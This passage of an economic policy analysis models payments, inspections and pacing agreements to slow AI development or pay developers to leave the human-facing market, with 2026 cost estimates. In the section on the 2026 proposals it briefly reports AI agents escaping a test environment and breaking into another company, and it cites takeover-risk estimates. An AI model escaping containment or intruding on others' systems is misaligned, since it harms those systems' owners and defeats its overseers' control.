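The logarithm measures the temptation to cheat. If T = 10, C = 6 and R = 4, the logarithm is ln 3, or about 1.10, and inspectors need a two-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time. If a payment raises C to 7, the logarithm falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, and inspectors need only a one-in-two chance.

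But when one country pays the other, the payer's C goes down. Inspectors have to deter both countries, so they need enough monitoring to deter the one that is more tempted. In the table, T stays at 10 and R at 4 for both countries, and each has 12 months to respond.

| | Payer's C | Payer's temptation | Recipient's C | Recipient's temptation | Findings needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
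| Equal gains, no payment | 6 | 1.10 | 6 | 1.10 | 0.092 |
| Equal gains, payment of 1 | 5 | 1.79 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.149 |
| Payer gains more, no payment | 8 | 0.41 | 6 | 1.10 | 0.092 |
| Payer gains more, payment of 1 | 7 | 0.69 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.058 |

The payment makes things worse when both countries gain equally from the pause, because the payer becomes more likely to cheat. It helps when the payer gains more than the recipient. In that case, it also makes inspections easier to afford, because a country will pay for monitoring only up to its gain from the agreement, C − R, and the payment raises the smaller of the two gains from 2 to 3.

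These figures assume that the recipient loses the payment if it cheats. If it keeps the payment until inspectors catch it, T rises to 11 as well, and the recipient's temptation falls only to 0.85. Holding the payment in escrow would avoid this.

Some terms raise C for both countries. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so after 24 months the follower would need only 5.7. That leaves less time to respond to cheating, so the countries need more monitoring, and after about 19 months they need more than they are willing to accept. If the follower matches the leader's safety research and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more to both countries, and the agreement lasts about 25 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration,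 so these dates are not forecasts, but the example shows that an agreement can weaken even if neither side has cheated.

### Turning shared AI to the forbidden use

The formula also gives the most that shared technology can help a cheat without making the agreement harder to enforce. In the example where C is 6, T − R is three times C − R. If shared technology adds 1 to C and 3 to T, the ratio stays at three and the country needs as much watching as before. If it adds 1 to C but more than 3 to T, the payoff from cheating, the agreement becomes harder to enforce, even though the recipient likes it better.

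Sharing chips is especially risky because it also reduces the time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a laggard that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This conflicts with Stafford and Trager's solution, in which the laggard must stay strong enough to resume the race if the leader stops paying, because such a laggard may also be able to resume in secret.

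An agreement on human-facing AI would forbid using shared technology to build assistants or companions, and some technologies are much harder than others to use that way. Finished discoveries are the safest to share, because nobody can turn a drug formula or a new battery material into a chatbot. A trained scientific model is riskier. Even if its developer left human conversation out of the training data, the recipient could train it further on text from the internet, which is easy to get. Chips and general training methods are as useful for building assistants as for studying proteins.

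Suppliers of nuclear fuel have handled a similar problem by keeping control of the dangerous material. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station on the condition that Iran returns it after use, so Iran gets electricity without keeping the plutonium that forms in the fuel. An AI leader could likewise keep a scientific model on its own computers and let foreign laboratories send it questions. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could share narrow or older models, filter their answers, and cut off access if the recipient broke the agreement.

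But the leader can cut off remote access, just as it can stop paying cash instalments. The laggard would keep the results it already had but would have lost years of its own research, so the more easily the leader can withdraw the technology, the less reason the laggard has to trust the offer. The post suggests that China could halt its advanced AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. This would preserve some of China's bargaining power, though its engineers would lose practice and its idle chips would become outdated. The post also warns that no promise may be credible if the leader is close to having AI so powerful that it could break any agreement without serious consequences.

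A state would find it harder to benefit from secretly building human-facing AI than from secretly building a bomb, which can deter enemies without being used. An AI assistant earns money only if people use it, so inspectors should be able to catch most commercial cheating. They would have more trouble catching a government that wanted persuasive AI for propaganda or intelligence work, because it could train the model in an undeclared data centre and never offer it to the public.

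## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they would accept slower development if their rivals slowed down too. The measures they proposed include no payment. These measures would limit the training of new models but let companies keep selling existing ones, so they would cost companies much less than leaving a market.

### From the July letter to the December meeting

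In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The letter includes no compensation or way of sharing losses.

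A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then developers in democratic countries would agree on limits, and finally those countries' governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. None of these steps involves payment. Amodei expected coordination to allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That expectation is reasonable if every company slows by the same amount and customers keep buying, because then no company falls behind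 another.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. About a week after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. If a joint slowdown is legally risky, one in which competitors also paid each other would be riskier, as the drug companies found.

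On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and power for regulators to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,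 called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports these proposals and adds that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that large laboratories could absorb the costs of such rules but smaller companies couldn't.

### A slowdown that protects sales

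The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, a week after the July letter. It suggests that the government require each leading developer to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Developers that used the safety allowance for other research would gain little, because they would have to share what they learned with their competitors.

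The plan offers developers no compensation and mentions subsidies only in a list of ways to influence companies. It sets a minimum share of computing for customers, partly so that developers can keep earning. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill on customers in the first half of 2026, so a 70 percent minimum would more than double their share. The change might even raise Anthropic's profits, since the company would spend less on research and have more capacity to sell.

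A science-only agreement would close the business that the AI Futures Project wants to keep open, so support for pacing is weak evidence that developers would accept science-only AI without payment.

### What the pauses cost

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has several times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He gives no dollar figure. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical commentator's blog Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei's estimate that withholding the Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

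Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, contrasts the delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed that the last one led a ranking of coding agents. The delay can't have caused that success, because a model that Anthropic began training in November would not have been on sale by then. Google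 might gain in 2027, when the postponed model reaches customers late.

Suppose that model would add $20 billion a year to what Anthropic keeps after serving customers. A six-week delay would then cost Anthropic about $2.3 billion one time, if no customers left for good. Leaving the human-facing market would cost it about $45 billion every year.

Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the second essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The company also joined a major stock index that day, which obliged index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the proposed slowdown. The same article cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who argues that a slowdown would help the laboratories financially because each new model costs so much more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, which would reduce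 his company's chip sales.

### When firms slow down without being paid

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention. Firms in their model watch each other and can change speed at any time, whereas firms in the race models behind the windfall clause choose their level of safety once.

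Each firm picks a development speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability society can handle, rises at a steady speed g, slower than a firm can go at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

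e^(αA − βB).

Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, with α greater than β.

In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant yearly rate h whenever the leader is above the threshold. If the firms start level at the threshold and both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If they both keep to the speed of the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only g(α − β) but there is no danger. Pacing is better for both when the danger outweighs the lost growth:

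h > (1 − g)(α − β).

If the danger is smaller than this, an agreement to pace can't last. Either firm can start racing and do at least as well as if both had raced from the start, because its rival can at best keep up.

When the danger is somewhat larger, both firms would prefer to pace, but they may still race. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens can't remove the danger by slowing down, and it would lose business. This reasoning fails once

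h > (1 − g)α,

because a firm with a lead would then rather wait at the safety threshold than press on, even while its rival is catching up. Neither firm can then expect the other to race forever.

Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 12 percent (α = 0.2 and β = 0.12), and safety advances at half of full speed.

| Yearly rate of disaster above the threshold | Result |
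|---|---|
| Below 4% | The firms race |
| 4% to 10% | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | The firms pace |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2 and 5 percent.

Public statements could matter most in the middle range, where firms need confidence in each other more than they need money. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

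The AI Futures Project gives, only as an example, a 75 percent chance that AI would take over during 18 months of development at full speed. That is a yearly rate of about 92 percent, far above either cutoff. In this model, executives who believed in a rate close to that should slow down without payment. Most executives probably think the danger is smaller. Real firms also face two difficulties that this simple model leaves out: they can hide their progress, and there are more than two of them.

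Fudenberg and Koh examine the first by supposing that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. The longer a firm takes to deploy, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could help, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches points out that the only evidence that Anthropic planned to start training in November comes from Anthropic.

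### More competitors, rewards and fees

In "The AGI Race and Existential Risk", Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Each firm in the model spends a larger share on speed when it has more rivals, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work. Firms may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part.

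For example, suppose five firms compete for a prize worth 100, a disaster would cost every firm 100, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If there is no disaster, each firm is equally likely to win the prize, so each expects to gain 8 and lose 60, a net loss of 52. If one firm drops out and the chance of disaster falls only to 58 percent, that firm expects to lose 58, so it keeps racing. A payment of 6 would persuade it to stop alone. If all five could stop together, each would be 52 better off and would need no payment to sign an agreement, though they would still have to prevent cheating.

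The three economists also find that a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower may lead its rivals to slow down too. Cutting every firm's resources doesn't always help, because extra resources can let firms spend more on safety when there are few competitors. They suggest that governments might limit the number of firms and support those that remain. This support would be a kind of side payment, but for developing AI more carefully.

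Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare rewards with punishments. Developers in their model can follow safety precautions, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out their gains. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, developers do better if they all take precautions once the chance of disaster exceeds 33 percent. But developers who copy their most successful competitors tend to skip precautions until that chance exceeds 78 percent.

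Between those figures, careful developers can give up some of their speed to slow a reckless rival or to help another careful one. Han and colleagues find that punishment can work but may also hold back useful innovation, while in several scenarios rewards keep development safe and make it faster. A developer that still sells assistants would welcome the extra speed. It would be worth much less to a developer that had left the market, since it would help only that developer's scientific business.

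*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes an intermediary that would help laboratories share computing power, data and discoveries, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to two laboratories but would cost them 12 to arrange themselves. They would accept an intermediary's fee of up to 10. The fee should equal the expected damage from the deal speeding up AI development. If that damage is 7, the laboratories pay 7 and keep 3. If it is 11, they refuse the deal, which is the right result because the damage would exceed their gain.

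If the research the scheme pays for also makes AI more capable, the scheme fails, and arranging more deals doesn't help. It also raises money only while laboratories keep developing AI together, so it would be a poor source of income for developers that had stopped.

### Why leaving the market is different

All these models concern a danger that developers create for themselves or share with their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm also keeps its current profits when it pauses, whereas a developer that leaves the human-facing market immediately gives up most of its profits.

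The earlier three-firm example showed that a shared danger lowers the payment firms need, but it used a single chance of disaster. Suppose instead that selling human-facing AI carries a yearly rate of disaster h, that the danger ends if all three firms leave, and that firms discount future money at 10 percent a year. Under that danger, the 20 a year that a firm earns in competition is worth the same as a safe income of 20 × 0.1/(0.1 + h). The firm would still earn 2 from science, so the payment it needs to sign is

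T = 20 × 0.1/(0.1 + h) − 2.

If a developer that cheats would lose the payment but could go on selling alone, the payment that deters cheating has the same form, with 45 in place of 20.

| Danger from selling human-facing AI | Yearly payment needed to sign | Yearly payment needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 43 |
| 4% a year | 12.3 | 30.1 |
| 10% a year | 8 | 20.5 |

A danger of 10 percent a year cuts both payments by more than half. The danger would have to reach 90 percent a year for firms to sign without payment, compared with the 4 to 10 percent that could make pacing worthwhile in the earlier example.

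The executives who called for pacing in 2026 worried mostly about AI that builds its successors, escapes control or attacks computer systems. They may consider an ordinary chatbot or office agent fairly harmless, and Anthropic released new versions of two of its models three weeks before the second essay. A developer that sees no danger in human-facing products would need the full payment of 18 to leave the market. Evidence that a model's knowledge of people makes it harder to control could lower that payment, but only if developers also expected the danger to end when they left. If another company kept selling the same products, a developer would face the same risk whether it stayed or left, and the payment would return to 18.

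## What it would cost to pay developers to leave the market

None of the schemes described so far includes an estimate of what it would cost to take Anthropic and OpenAI out of the market for human-facing AI. The estimate below is the author's own. Many of its inputs are guesses, so the results are accurate to one significant digit at best. The estimate covers only these two developers because Google and Meta don't publish separate figures for their assistants.

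### Revenue and margins

Anthropic's annualized revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month (The Korea Times, *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). The total is about $131 billion a year under the wide boundary, which counts coding agents as human-facing.

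The narrow boundary excludes coding. Coding is again assumed to bring in half of Anthropic's revenue, but the guess for OpenAI rises from a fifth to 30 percent because its coding tools caught on in the third quarter and business customers overtook consumers as its main source of revenue (Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*). Subtracting coding revenue leaves about $76 billion.

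These revenue figures could mislead a payer. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, notes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, counts only its own share of some sales made through cloud companies. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the $50 billion OpenAI announced in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Reuters' sources described $70 billion as a forecast for the end of the year, so the difference may have come from a misunderstanding. But a payer that had paid 30 cents per dollar of revenue based on the higher number would have overpaid by $6 billion a year.

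A developer that left the market would lose less of each dollar of revenue if it also cut other spending. Anthropic would lose the 66 cents estimated earlier if it kept spending as much on research. If it gave up nearly all its research too, it would lose closer to 15 cents, because its adjusted operating margin was about 15 percent in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The central case here is 30 cents, which assumes that a developer confined to science could save 36 of the 66 cents by cutting research and staff.

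The same rates are generous to OpenAI. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that its adjusted margin was minus 109 percent in the third quarter. On that measure, OpenAI would save money by shutting down, though its investors clearly expect the losses to end.

### Three prices

Keeping both developers from cheating takes a higher yearly payment than getting them to sign. If a developer that broke the agreement won back all its own customers and half of its absent rival's, Anthropic's revenue would be about $106 billion and OpenAI's about $90 billion. Deterring both would therefore cost one and a half times as much as getting them to sign. This assumes that inspectors always catch a developer that cheats after a year, and that losing the payment is the only penalty.

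| Kept from each dollar of revenue | Narrow boundary: to sign | Narrow boundary: to deter cheating | Wide boundary: to sign | Wide boundary: to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | $11 billion | $17 billion | $20 billion | $29 billion |
| 30 cents | $23 billion | $34 billion | $39 billion | $59 billion |
| 66 cents | $50 billion | $75 billion | $86 billion | $130 billion |

A developer that cheated might do better than this, since the lone seller in the earlier three-firm example earned more than twice what it had earned in competition. But a developer that had sold off its computing capacity would need time to get it back.

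Instead of paying every year, a government could buy Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting stock options and similar claims, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The buyer would get Anthropic's roughly $235 billion in cash, including what it raised in November, so the net price is nearer $1.6 trillion. OpenAI is seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Together they would cost about $2.8 trillion, not including any premium to persuade shareholders to sell.

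Anthropic's founders would have to agree, because they hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to the company's shareholders (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

The buyer would also take on Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which Observer puts at $900.9 billion, including $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Investors have priced the shares on the expectation that customers will cover those costs, but a buyer that closed the products would have to cover them itself. If the buyer could recover half the money by reselling the capacity, closing Anthropic would still cost another $450 billion. Even half may be optimistic, because two of the largest customers for computing power would have just left the market.

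At an 8 percent return, $2.8 trillion would earn about $225 billion a year, nearly six times the central signing payment of $39 billion. That payment might buy a one-year pause, but shareholders who expected fast growth wouldn't accept it as a permanent settlement.

### Growth, detection and fines

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, reports that Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to be $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and more than $600 billion in 2030. At 30 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic's signing payment would grow from $24 billion now to about $180 billion in 2030. Goldman led the share sale, so it had a reason to be optimistic. It also forecasts an operating profit of only $65.2 billion in 2030, or about 11 cents per dollar of revenue.

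The table shows how the central case under the wide boundary changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly payment to sign | Yearly payment that also deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | $39 billion | $59 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue reaches $136 billion | $56 billion | $84 billion |
| Inspectors catch 90% of cheats | $39 billion | $66 billion |
| Inspectors catch 50% of cheats | $39 billion | $118 billion |
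| 90% detection, with fines totalling $26 billion | $39 billion | $39 billion |
| Inspectors stop every cheat after three months | $39 billion | $39 billion |

The last row assumes that a developer that cheats loses the whole year's payment. Three months of sales would bring the two developers about $15 billion, much less than they would forfeit, so no fine is necessary. A government should therefore be willing to spend billions of dollars a year on fast inspection before raising the payments.

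The break-even fine is the smallest fine that, combined with the signing payment, prevents cheating. If inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats, the payment and fine must add up to about $35 billion for Anthropic and $30 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's signing payment is $24 billion, so its fine must be at least $11 billion. OpenAI's payment is $15 billion, so its fine must be at least $15 billion. OpenAI needs the larger fine, even though it is the smaller company, because it has more to gain from its rival's absence. If inspectors catch only half of cheats, both fines rise to about $39 billion.

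Anthropic could deposit an $11 billion bond from the cash it holds. Depositing $15 billion would be harder for OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

Detection and fines matter less for an outright purchase, because the new owner has no reason to cheat. The purchase price depends much more on investors' mood. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, but some would pay only $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in November. Buying at the lower price would save a government $900 billion, but news of its plans would probably push the price back up.

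### What governments already pay for

The US government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, roughly half of it for defence. In 2024 the National Institutes of Health, which pay for much of the country's medical research, had a budget of about $48 billion, and the National Science Foundation had about $9 billion. The central signing payment would be about four times the National Science Foundation's 2024 budget. The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, averages about €14 billion a year.

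Public spending on AI research is much smaller. Outside defence, the US government has been spending roughly $3 billion a year. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended raising this to $32 billion a year by 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the target in 2024, but Congress has provided far less.

Programmes that pay people to stop producing something are usually small too. The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers about $2 billion a year to take land out of production. Germany promised two power companies, RWE and LEAG, €4.35 billion in total to close their plants that burn lignite, a dirty kind of coal. Both companies could still sell electricity from other sources, and cheaper power was already replacing lignite.

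Relative to government spending, the closest match to an outright purchase is Britain's payment to slave owners when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. It paid them £20 million, about 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. Britain borrowed most of the money and finished repaying the debt in 2015. The same share of US federal spending, which is now about $7 trillion a year, would be $2.8 trillion, almost exactly the price of Anthropic and OpenAI.

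Governments can spend on this scale in an emergency. The Paycheck Protection Program, which supported American businesses during the COVID pandemic, gave out about $800 billion in 2020 and 2021, mostly in loans that borrowers never had to repay. That would cover the central signing payment of $39 billion a year, or about $115 per American, for 20 years. But voters could see the closed shops in 2020, while the danger from human-facing AI is still disputed.

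### What each payer could raise

The leading sellers of chip-design and simulation software earn $13 billion a year. If the two developers took over those earnings, and each dollar reduced the payment they needed by 30 cents, the payment would fall by about $4 billion a year.

A windfall clause would raise nothing from them now, and Anthropic would still owe nothing in 2030 if Goldman is right.

Anthropic and its founders have made a different kind of commitment that could be worth far more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the company has issued just under 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit subsidiary, and that the founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of theirs. At the first day's closing price, these shares add up to more than $200 billion. Most of that value would disappear if Anthropic left the market,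 so the shares would be a poor way to pay for its departure. The subsidiary and the founders could sell some of them beforehand, but the buyers would then bear the loss.

Public purchasing could contribute more. Suppose Congress spent the recommended $32 billion a year on AI research, all of it with developers that stayed out of the human-facing market. Most of the money would pay for the research itself. If a quarter of it paid developers to stay out, that would provide $8 billion a year.

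An intergovernmental fund might raise about the same. In December 2024 governments pledged $23.7 billion over three years to the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries. That is about $8 billion a year, roughly sixty times the ozone fund's annual average. A fund for AI restraint would struggle to raise that much, because other countries' taxpayers would have to compensate the shareholders of rich American companies.

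Companies that stay in the market could also pay a levy. The United States used a similar levy in 2004, when it ended the tobacco quotas that limited how much each farm could grow. Cigarette makers and importers paid about $10 billion over ten years to the farmers and quota owners. The levy bought out the privilege of holding a quota, but farmers could still grow tobacco, so cigarette makers still had plenty of leaf to buy.

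For AI, a levy would raise more money the more the agreement failed. If half of the two developers' customers moved to Google, Meta and others, those companies would gain about $65 billion in revenue and keep about $20 billion of it. A levy that took all of this extra income would cover half the central signing payment. If every customer moved, the levy could cover the full payment, but people would be using as much human-facing AI as before.

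| Source | Yearly amount | Share of the $39 billion needed to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from science | $4 billion | 10% |
| Windfall clause at present profits | $0 | 0% |
| Exclusivity fees in public purchasing | $8 billion | 20% |
| Fund between states | $8 billion | 20% |
| Levy on remaining sellers, if half the customers move to them | $20 billion | 50% |

### Combinations that come close

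Without the levy, these sources add up to $20 billion a year. That matches the signing payment under the wide boundary if developers lose only 15 cents of each dollar, and comes close to the $23 billion needed under the narrow boundary if they lose 30 cents. Both cases require that inspectors catch nearly all cheats, fines are at or above the break-even level, revenue stops growing, and Congress increases non-defence AI research spending about tenfold. If developers lose 66 cents of each dollar, the money covers less than half the payment under either boundary.

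The sum would cover a larger share of the cost if the agreement applied only to products sold to consumers. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, reported that business customers provide 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that they now provide most of OpenAI's. Consumer revenue would then be at most about $41 billion, and the signing payment at most about $12 billion. But developers could still sell office agents, which need to understand people as well as any companion or tutor does.

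Developers could instead switch to the weaker assistants described earlier. If that let them keep 80 percent of their profit, the signing payment would fall to $8 billion, which either the exclusivity fees or the fund could cover alone. The total break-even fine would still be about $27 billion, assuming, as in the earlier example, that a developer that cheated by selling a full assistant would earn 1.6 times its old profit. Of the arrangements that would change what most people use, this is the only one a government could afford without a large new programme, though it is less clear whether it would make anyone safer.

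A government could also ban the products and pay whatever it thought fair. In 1887 the US Supreme Court ruled that Kansas could prohibit beer without compensating a brewer, so American companies can't count on full compensation for a ban. Suppose the government paid each developer $5 billion a year. If it had a 90 percent chance of detecting cheating, it could deter it with fines of about $30 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. This would be cheap for taxpayers, but the developers would be much worse off than with no scheme and would probably fight it in court and in Congress. Those with the means might move abroad.

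### What the sum leaves out

Users would suffer the largest loss that the calculation omits. The earlier estimate of $97 billion for American users in 2024 is already more than twice the central signing payment. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026)). More than a billion people therefore use it without paying, and revenue figures would not include their loss.

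The calculation also leaves out every other developer. If Google's human-facing AI brought in as much as OpenAI's, the signing payment would rise by another $15 billion. Anthropic is unlikely to leave the market while Google stays. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

Outsiders would replace some of what the two developers had sold. If they replaced 40 percent, the government would pay $39 billion to remove the other 60 percent, equivalent to $65 billion for removing all of it. The Conservation Reserve Program may have had a milder version of this problem. The economist JunJie Wu estimated in 2000 that for every 100 acres farmers retired in the central United States, they brought about 20 acres of other land into production. Other economists later questioned whether the programme had caused this.

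Some companies might enter the market only to be paid to leave it. Payments to destroy HFC-23 created a similar incentive. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas that chemical factories produce as a by-product of making the coolant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in poorer countries could earn carbon credits by destroying the gas. Michael Wara, writing in Nature in 2007, calculated that the credits were worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories could earn more from the credits than from the coolant, so they had reason to make extra coolant just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The programme excluded new factories and capped the credits each existing factory could earn, and the European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

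An AI start-up could make a similar calculation. Suppose it costs $2 billion to launch a convincing assistant, and the payer buys out one newcomer in three for $10 billion. A newcomer can then expect an average of $3.3 billion from the buy-out, so it makes sense to enter even if the assistant earns nothing. The launch money would not be hard to raise. Anthropic and its founders raised more than $107 billion from a single set of share sales in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That sum would be enough to launch about 50 such start-ups.

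The payer could discourage start-ups from entering the market just to be paid to leave by offering them no more than they had spent. Those that were bought out would only break even, and the rest would lose money. But a start-up that had attracted real customers would turn the offer down. To remove it, the payer would have to match what its business was worth, and other investors would notice the price.
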